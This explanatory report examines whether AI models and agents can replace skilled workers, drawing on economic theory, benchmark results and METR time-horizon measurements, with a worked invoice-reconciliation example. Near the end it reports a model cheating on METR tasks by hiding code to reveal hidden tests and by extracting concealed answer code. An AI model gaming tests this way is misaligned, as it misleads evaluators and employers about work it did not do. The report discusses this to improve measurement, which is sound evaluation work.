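# Can today's language and vision models replace skilled workers? The evidence

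## What it means to replace a skilled worker

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, reports, computer code and commands for other software. The companies that build the strongest models now sell them for professional work. Results differ widely on whether these models can replace skilled people. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model it released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to solve long-open problems. Yet the same model met the standard of the paid professional on only 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance jobs. The best model on that test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%. Both freelance figures come from the ranking of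 10 November 2026, as reported by Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

Researchers built the freelance test because of a gap like this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) says that scores on research-style tests had risen fast, but that it remained unclear what the rise meant for economic value. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. The reason depends on what the software does in each case and on what "replace" means.

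### Models, agents and scaffolds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. The list changes within weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November 2026. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable generally available model for technical fields in *Claude Fable 5.2*. Google calls Gemini 4 Carbon its "most powerful model" in *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), and also has the newer Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*; the model came out a week after the freelance ranking above. Which model is best depends on the test. Fable 5.2 passed Carbon to top the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points,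 as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of eleven high-value fields but called it bad at software engineering. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model.

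Fable 5.2 is also a vision-language model, so it takes both images and text as input and answers in text or actions. That matters in an office because many paper documents arrive as images.

Suppose a clerk at a building merchant reconciles 400 supplier invoices a month. Before the firm pays each one, the clerk checks that somebody ordered the goods, that they arrived, that the price is the agreed one and that the firm has not already paid. One invoice, a slightly crooked scan, charges £297.60 for 48 bags of mortar at £6.20 each. A vision-language model on its own can read the scan and return the figures as a table. If the clerk also pastes in the purchase order (50 bags at £5.90) and the delivery note (48 bags, two to follow), the model can detect that the price is 30p a bag too high, or £14.40 on the invoice. The clerk still has to find the documents and resolve the discrepancy.

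An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a new prompt for each. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use two criteria: the system operates in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a desktop, and it follows a loop of observation and action. With the mortar invoice the loop might run like this:

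1. The software passes the scan to the model with an instruction to reconcile it.
2. The model answers with a command to search the accounting system for the order number. The software runs the search and feeds the result back as new input.
3. The next command fetches the delivery note. The quantity matches the invoice and the price does not match the order.
4. The model searches the mailbox and turns up a message in which the supplier announced higher prices from the first of the month. The merchant had placed its order three days earlier.
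5. Which date counts depends on the supply contract. The model looks for it, finds nothing, puts the invoice on hold and drafts a question to the supplier.

Each round of command and result is a turn, and a task can take many turns. On one set of tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) presents GPT-6 Astra as a step from generating responses towards doing multi-step work directly in software.

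The scaffold (or harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a work loop. The merchant's scaffold determines whether the agent can open the mailbox, whether it may release a payment, and whether it has any record of the same supplier overcharging in March. The firm can change all of this without touching the model. Test results also depend on the scaffold, so a score on this sort of work belongs to the model and scaffold together. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that runs the freelance test with the data company Scale AI, describes an elaborate set-up. Each model works in its own maker's coding agent, with an added tool that takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot. It has a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second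 agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, until it has no more complaints or the money runs out. The aim is good elicitation, the term for how well a test set-up brings out what a model can do. Poor elicitation understates the model's ability.

### Doing it once, doing it reliably, doing without the clerk

Someone who says that AI "can do" invoice reconciliation may mean that an agent has done it, that an agent does it reliably, or that a merchant no longer needs a clerk. People switch between these claims without noticing, although each requires quite different evidence.

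A single demonstration is enough to support the weakest claim, and for some purposes one success is enough. Solving an open problem in mathematics takes only one correct proof, which other mathematicians can check, and failed attempts use up little besides computing time. This is one reason employers can infer less from a model's success in research mathematics than they might expect.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when the same or similar work recurs, as invoices do every month. If an agent gets 99% of 400 invoices right, four are wrong, and nobody knows which four. Either a person checks all 400 again or the firm accepts the mistakes, which is fine if they resemble the £14.40 error but not if one is a payment to a fraudster. Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any error makes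 the task fail, then the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 40, that is about 45%. The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that finds and repairs its own errors, and it shows why that ability is so valuable.

An agent's average success rate may not show which projects it can do reliably, which is what an employer most needs to know. A rate of 41% could mean that the agent always succeeds on 41% of projects and never on the rest, or that it has a 41% chance of succeeding on each one. In the first case, a manager can learn which projects to hand over and check them less closely. In the second, no project is safe to hand over, and the agent is useful only where someone can quickly tell good work from bad.

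Even if the agent were perfectly reliable on invoices, the merchant would still need somebody to handle the cases it puts on hold and to phone the supplier who never answers email. The clerk may also run the petty cash, train new staff and remember that a certain customer pays late every August but always pays.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a result, such as reconciling this month's invoices. A job is everything an employer pays one person to do, including the tasks nobody wrote down. Research on AI and work relies heavily on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries for accountants. Wang and colleagues count 743 occupations in it that involve computer use, with 5,806 computer-based tasks among them, or about eight per occupation. Such a list is convenient for studying what a model can do, but it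 shows much less about how the tasks fit together or what happens to a job when some of them are removed.

Substitution means that an employer uses a model to get the same work done with less paid human time. Augmentation means that a person keeps the work and does it faster or better with a model's help. Suppose that the merchant has five clerks who each spend 60% of the week on invoices, or three full-time posts in total. An agent takes over the matching, and checking its output takes half a post, so the clerks' remaining work, including the checking, fills two and a half posts. If the merchant goes down to three clerks, that is substitution, and two people lose their jobs even though the agent could not do the whole of anyone's job. If the merchant instead keeps all five, and they use the time saved to recover overcharges that the firm used to let go, that is augmentation. The model, the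 scaffold and the error rate are the same in both cases, so no test of the model could distinguish them.

Freelance projects are unusual because the task is almost the whole of what the worker was hired to do. Scale AI gives this as the advantage of using them, since each project is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a finished file or files to deliver. A client who gets an acceptable logo from an agent has done without the designer, at least for that logo. Employees' work is rarely so self-contained. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, the freelance test also leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and assignments that run for months, so a percentage of its projects can't be read as a percentage of all remote work.

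### Beyond content production

Content production is making text, images, audio or video to a brief, where the client wants only the item itself. A fair amount of the freelance test is work of this kind. One of the Center for AI Safety's examples is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, made to fit a voiceover the client supplied. If the client likes the film, the job is done. Another example, a dimensioned floor plan drawn from a scanned land-registry plan, site photographs and measurements, is not content production. It is also a picture, but it must match the actual room because someone may use it to order a bathroom.

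Most skilled work, like the floor plan, involves more than producing a file. The worker first has to find out what is wanted, which may differ from what the client asked for. The information sits in messy records and awkward software, and some of it may be missing, like the contract in the merchant's files. The worker also takes actions that a new draft cannot undo, such as paying the supplier, closing the valve or giving the injection. The worker then checks the result against something other than the brief, and somebody answers for it to a client, an employer or a court. Wang and colleagues sort work activities into information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output, and a judge who sees only the finished file has to guess at the first three.

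A nurse on a surgical ward writes observations, handover notes and discharge letters, and a model could draft much of this. She also notices that a patient who says he feels fine has turned grey and is breathing too fast. She checks his drain, decides to wake the doctor, and gives the patient medication. If the dose is wrong, she could lose her registration.

A structural engineer does far more of the work on a computer, so an agent can attempt more of it. Suppose a homeowner wants a wall taken out. Calculating the new beam is routine. It is less routine to suspect that the house differs from its 1960s drawings and have a builder open up the ceiling to check. Many jurisdictions also require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for certain designs, so a firm whose agent did flawless calculations would still need people to sign those designs, though it might need fewer of them.

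An account manager, who looks after a company's existing clients, doesn't do physical work like the nurse and usually doesn't need a licence like the engineer. Nearly all the work happens by email, by phone and in a customer database. But the database may list a client as satisfied when the client actually complained to a colleague who half-promised a discount and has since left. To secure the renewal, the account manager has to find this out and then make a promise that the client will hold the company to. Of the three jobs, this is probably the one where replacement depends most on how good the models get, because physical work and licensing law protect it least.

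### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of study covers every step from a model answering correctly to an employer cutting its payroll. The studies that come closest to measuring payroll are also the slowest. Employment figures published in December 2026, for example, describe what employers did with the models available some months earlier. A yes to one question in the table does not imply a yes to the next. These questions are also separate from whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ, and a merchant could do without an invoice clerk long before anyone builds it.

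| Kind of evidence | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Economic theory | If a model can do a task, under what conditions does it pay an employer to use less of a person's time? |
| Tests with checkable answers | Can a model solve a well-specified problem whose answer someone can verify? |
| Tests of vision | Can a model get from a page, a screen or a scene what a worker would need from it? |
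| Whole professional assignments | Is the finished work good enough to accept? |
| Experiments with workers | Do people work faster or better with a model than without one? |
| Systems in use | What happens once an organisation puts a model into its daily work? |
| Labour-market data | Are employers hiring, keeping or paying fewer people in the affected jobs? |

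## Economic theory: when a capable model replaces a person

An employer with a capable agent still has to decide which work to give it and whether that saves money. Economists usually analyze this decision one task at a time. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated a job as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They concluded that computers could do the tasks that follow explicit rules, which they called routine. Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in nonroutine ones. A lawyer, for example, does better legal research with a quick and complete search of the literature.

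The three economists tested this on US job descriptions and employment data from 1960 to 1998. They scored occupations from 0 to 100 by where they would have ranked in 1960. As people moved into different occupations between 1970 and 1998, the average score for routine mental work fell 8.7 points and the score for nonroutine work with other people rose 11.5. Jobs with the same title also changed, and those changes account for almost half of the extra demand for college graduates that the theory explains.

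Their line between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer holds. They counted reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for it, but today's models learn from examples instead. Their method has lasted better, and so has a point they warn about in a footnote, that a machine need not do everything the person did. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work without checking signatures or making conversation.

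Automation can also lead to new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people, and a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks arise where people have the advantage. They attribute slow employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. The two effects need not balance, and a new task does not reinstate workers if a general model can do it equally well.

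The effect of automation on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans reasons that if software takes over the bookkeeping and leaves the awkward cases, fewer people qualify for the job and those who do can earn more. If it takes over the hardest part, more people can do the rest, and pay falls.

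### When an attempt is worth its price

For a single task, the employer's decision comes down to a short formula. Trying the agent first pays if

run cost + checking cost + (1 − *p*) × cost of redoing the work < cost of a person

where *p* is the agent's chance of success. Take a project for which a professional charges $600. The agent costs $150 to run, and somebody spends $60 worth of time checking the result. If the agent succeeds 16% of the time, the expected total is 150 + 60 + 0.84 × 600 = $714, so the firm loses $114 by trying. It breaks even at 35%. The reason is simple enough: an attempt costs $210 and has a chance *p* of saving $600, so *p* has to be at least 210/600. At 41.3%, the best rate on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, the total would be about $562, though actual projects have other prices.

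The formula sends every failure to the professional. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume instead that the AI tries again until its work passes the check. With the same invented prices, the two approaches compare like this:

| Agent's chance of success | A professional redoes failures | The agent retries until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | $714 | $1,313 |
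| 35% | $600 | $600 |
| 60% | $450 | $350 |
| 82% | $318 | $256 |

Once the agent is past break-even, retrying is cheaper than having a person redo the task, but only if the agent's failures are partly random. An agent that can't read a certain kind of drawing will fail on the fifth attempt too. Demirer and colleagues count only human time, reasoning that a subscription makes each extra run free. If that were true here, retrying at 16% would cost $375, far less than the professional. The price of a run therefore matters a lot, and agents that work for hours can be expensive.

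Both calculations assume that the checker catches every failure. Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of projects and the checker misses one failure in ten, so 4% of all projects reach the client with something wrong. The firm doesn't pay to redo those, so its recorded cost falls from $450 to $426 per project, and careless checking makes the agent look cheaper. The true cost includes the harm from bad work. If each bad project does $4,350 of harm, the agent saves nothing, and at $10,000 it costs $826 per project. A fair comparison also has to include professionals' mistakes. If professionals deliver bad work 2% of the time, including when they redo the agent's failures, the break-even harm rises to about $6,400.

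The formula also treats a failed attempt as worthless, though it often has some value. If the professional can repair any failed draft for $300, using the agent saves money even if it never succeeds, because the total is only $150 + $60 + $300 = $510. But a plausible draft with a hidden mistake may take longer to fix than doing the job from scratch.

### Long tasks

Small error rates compound over a long task, so a small, steady improvement in the model can reverse an employer's decision about using it. If a task has 20 independent steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task only 36% of the time. On the $600 project, with a professional redoing the failures, the average cost is $319 at 99% per step and $595 at 95%, which is roughly break-even. At 94%, the firm loses $36 a project.

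These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent fixes none of them. If it gets 95% of its steps right but fixes four in five of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 36% to 82%. Errors also come in clusters. Suppose an agent misreads the brief 5% of the time, gets every step wrong when it does, and otherwise makes no mistakes. It then gets each step right 95% of the time and also completes the whole project correctly 95% of the time. An employer therefore can't calculate the success rate on a long task from the rate on short ones, and has to measure it.

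The number of steps given to an AI also affects how much time people spend checking its work. Demirer and colleagues use the term "chain" for a series of steps that an AI completes before a person checks only the final result. For example, a data scientist might ask an AI to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, then check only the report. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt needs only one check. In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is judged separately, only the last should go to the AI, and the total is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the total is 15.6 units, even though about three in four attempts fail.

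So it may make sense for an employer to give an AI a step it does badly, if the AI is suited to the steps before and after. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that someone checking the finished report will notice a mistake made two steps earlier. That seems optimistic when the mistake is a wrong figure in a data extract.

### The part that stays with a person

Even a perfect agent helps only with the work it does. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the point about computers in the 1960s. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. Making 30% of a job ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.37 times faster, and making that 30% instantaneous raises the figure only to 1.43. If checking the agent adds 5% of the old working time, the speedup in the tenfold case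 drops from 1.37 to 1.28.

A factor of 1.37 means that the same output takes 73% of the hours, but whether the firm needs fewer workers depends on how much more it sells when its price falls. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of ten workers who each go from making one calculator a day to making ten. The firm needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but more than ten if a lower price brings in enough new customers. If the price falls in step with the hours per unit, total hours fall when the elasticity of demand is below one and rise when it is above one. An elasticity of one means that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the 1.37 speed-up reduces total hours by about 15%, and at 1.5 it raises them by about 17%. Invoice reconciliation must be near the bottom of this range, because the building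 merchant has 400 invoices a month and won't sell more mortar just because matching them costs less.

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the hopeful view that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans replies that there might instead be less legal work for lawyers to do, and fewer lawyers doing it. If 90% of the work takes no time, each person can produce ten times as much. For all of them to stay fully employed, either clients must buy ten times as much or the remaining 10% must become a much bigger job.

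In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studied production in which a mistake in any of several tasks damages the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, so small differences in skill lead to large differences in output and wages. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the same multiplication to a single worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others.

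Suppose a job has five tasks and a 40-hour week, and a task done in eight hours has a quality of 1. In this theory, output is the product of the five qualities, and the quality of the worker's tasks rises in proportion to the time spent on them. If a machine takes over two tasks, the worker has 13⅓ hours for each of the other three, and the quality of each rises to 5/3. The product of those three is about 4.63, so output rises as long as the machine's quality on each of its two tasks is above about 0.46. Before counting its cost, a machine slightly less than half as good as the worker would still be worth using.

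This result depends on two-thirds more time making the work two-thirds better. If quality grew only with the square root of time, the machine would need a quality of 0.68. Extra time adds nothing to a task like confirming that 48 bags of mortar arrived, so the theory fits a difficult negotiation or a hard diagnosis much better than clerical work. Where it fits, partial automation can raise labour income, because the person now works on the bottleneck, the task that limits the value of everything else.

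### Why exposure is not a forecast

News reports about jobs at risk often rely on exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. The best-known early scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023), which counted a task as directly exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half. As Imas recounts, the paper found that around 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. A task can count as exposed whether AI would help a worker do it or replace the worker. If half of someone's working hours go to tasks that become twice as fast, the whole job still takes three-quarters of the original hours, which is a speed-up of 1.33 under Amdahl's law.

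Exposure scores of that kind are judgements about what AI could do, but newer data show what people use it for. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, matches conversations with its Claude models to tasks in the O\*NET database. Demirer and colleagues combined it with the older exposure scores and with information on the order in which workers do their tasks. They found that the steps AI did were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work when those steps were scattered.

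Their theory offers an explanation. In a simple example, a job has four steps, two of which suit AI fairly well. If the suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, chaining steps together isn't worthwhile, and a person does everything in 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, one check covers both, and the total falls to about 24. The exposure score is the same in both cases. One weakness is that a language model had to supply the task order for most occupations, but the clustering also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order. The usage data show that somebody used Claude for a task, but not whether an employer then paid for fewer hours.

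Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. Imas adds that scores can understate it. Suppose automating one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if that was the only task left, but only some of the worker's time if 19 others remain. Employers thus have more reason to automate narrow jobs, and Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure. Drivers also inspect vehicles and deal with breakdowns, so their job may be somewhat broader than this suggests. Still, employers do have this incentive, and no exposure score includes it.

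Employers also hire people for jobs that combine many tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. Telephone switching is an extreme case. Mechanical switching was invented in the 1880s, and operators came to make up over half of AT&T's workforce. Yet the company began replacing them only in the late 1910s and took nearly a century to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the links between switching calls and almost everything else the company did.

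### When no bottleneck is left

Most of these reasons for keeping people apply only if the machine does some task badly or some task is costly to separate from the rest. If a model can do every task well and cheaply, the worker has no bottleneck to concentrate on. The multiplication that made the last human task so valuable then becomes a reason to remove the person. Gans concedes part of this: once full automation is credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the firm has an alternative to the worker even while the worker is more productive.

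The change could also come suddenly. A reader commenting on Imas's post points out that a firm may see no reason to invest in automating a job while 19 tasks remain, but may do so once others have automated most of them and only one is left. Workers would grow steadily more valuable until the employer stopped needing them. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, small improvements in AI may have little effect until they reach a threshold that makes longer chains of steps worthwhile, and the firm then reassigns many steps at once. General models make sudden change more plausible than older machines did, because one release can improve reading, writing and software use together.

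Keeping a person on to supervise is not a sure protection either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a human who combines AI advice with their own information. Past a certain level of AI ability, the harm from misusing the advice outweighs what the human adds, and the best policy is to bypass the human. The more the human's information overlaps with the AI's, the lower that level is. Someone who knows what the customer said on the phone is therefore in a stronger position than someone who has only the same documents as the AI.

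Falling coordination costs would also weaken the protection that bundling gives workers. According to Princeton's summary of the work by Garicano and colleagues, AI could then take over more of the tasks and leave only "shells of jobs", which more people could do for lower pay. An agent that can read the mailbox, the accounts and the delivery notes itself reduces those costs, so AT&T's century-long automation may be a poor guide to how quickly AI could replace workers.

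The best reply is that some bottlenecks may last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a case in which people still have work even with unlimited computing power, because at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. But the existence of such a task is an assumption of the theory, and it would do little to protect someone who works entirely on a screen. Automation may also slow down as it nears completion. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which automation depends on data. Even where automation eventually becomes complete, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only slowly in the long run. But this result is for the whole economy, and work in a single occupation could still collapse suddenly.

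## Tests with checkable answers: exams, code and length of task

An employer deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how likely it is to succeed, and the easiest success rates to find come from tests that a computer can mark. For these tests, usually called benchmarks, researchers collect problems with known answers, run each new model on them and count how many it gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, and nobody has to argue about whether an answer is good.

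### Two hard exams

When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems, as QbitAI recounts in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% (97.6% before rounding) for GPT-6 Astra. That score comes from Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems from June 2026, which was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale could have lowered even a perfect mathematician's score on the old set, but they can't explain a score of 5%. The rise was not limited to OpenAI's models, since its table also puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 90.2%.

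Humanity's Last Exam is broader. Experts from over 100 fields wrote its questions, which are meant to be very difficult. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) put the leading systems at about 25%, up from about 5% at the start of that year. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to OpenAI's table. Both could use tools, so comparing them with the 2025 systems may somewhat overstate the improvement. GPT-6 Astra was eight points behind despite having nearly finished Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5.1 still got about a third of the exam wrong.

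Questions like these leave out much of what makes work hard. A FrontierMath problem is short, contains everything needed to solve it and has one right answer. The building merchant's agent, by contrast, got stuck because the supply contract was missing, and it could not have worked out the contents by reasoning. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee adds that it is sometimes unclear at work what task needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

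Models are also likely to do better on such questions than on other work of similar difficulty because of how they are trained. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick way to recognise success. The method has driven gains in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The skills that are easiest to test are therefore often the easiest to train, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a model does other work.

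### Seen problems and faulty checks

A score can mislead even as a measure of checkable skills. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming. Its 500 problems come from real open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it was before a programmer fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. A computer then checks the fix by running tests the model hasn't seen.

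In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the benchmark's problems.

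One of these faults lowers scores and the other raises them, but they don't cancel out. Suppose a bug report asks for a clearer error message, and the hidden test compares the new message word for word with the one the original programmer wrote. A model that writes an equally clear message in different words fails, while a model trained on the original fix can pass by repeating it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorized fixes rather than better programming.

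Careful testers make such mistakes too. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, revised its own set of 170 tasks. It removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get the marks without doing the work (METR, 2026).

Scores also depend on how a test is run, so differences of a few points between models are rarely worth much attention. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 59% and Claude Fable 5.1 52%, a gap of seven points. OpenAI reported 57.9% and 55.8%, a gap of about two. Astra scored 56% when Artificial Analysis ran it in OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI's figures are each model's best result across several levels of reasoning effort, and a customer may not want to pay for the highest level.

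### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

A percentage on a benchmark has no obvious meaning outside it. METR therefore measures models in a unit that employers already use, the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is estimated to complete at a given rate of success, usually 50%. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes its current procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

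1. METR collects tasks with a clear criterion of success that a computer can check. The January 2026 version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays people with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
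3. It runs the model six times on each task and looks for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80% for a stricter horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (*h*/*t*)*ᵇ*. Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and suppose that its odds fall to a quarter each time the task gets ten times as long, which makes *b* about 0.6. At ten hours the odds are 1 to 1. At one hour they are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is one hour.

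| Time a person needs | Agent's odds of success | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If the same curve held for very short tasks, the agent's 99% horizon would be about 17 seconds. That number is only a rough illustration. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. Still, the example shows that the ten-hour figure is of little use to someone who needs an agent to be right almost every time. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for ten hours.

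### From minutes to more than a working day

The horizons have grown greatly. The first five rows below are METR's estimates from January 2026, and the interval is its 95% confidence range.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
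| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which slightly lowered some of these figures. For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces the later data, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January estimates imply that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

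Horizons are far shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction, was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is therefore right to complain in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% bar leaves out reliable performance altogether. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow. That is a reasonable guess about the trend, but it doesn't make today's agents more reliable.

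The intervals widen because METR is running out of hard tasks. To locate a model's limit, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. In May 2026, METR put the limit of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

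OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different difficulty. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same basic scaffold. In some attempts it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. In another task it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

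| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. For an employer, counting it as a failure is probably right, because a bookkeeping agent that marks invoices as reconciled without reconciling them hasn't done the job.

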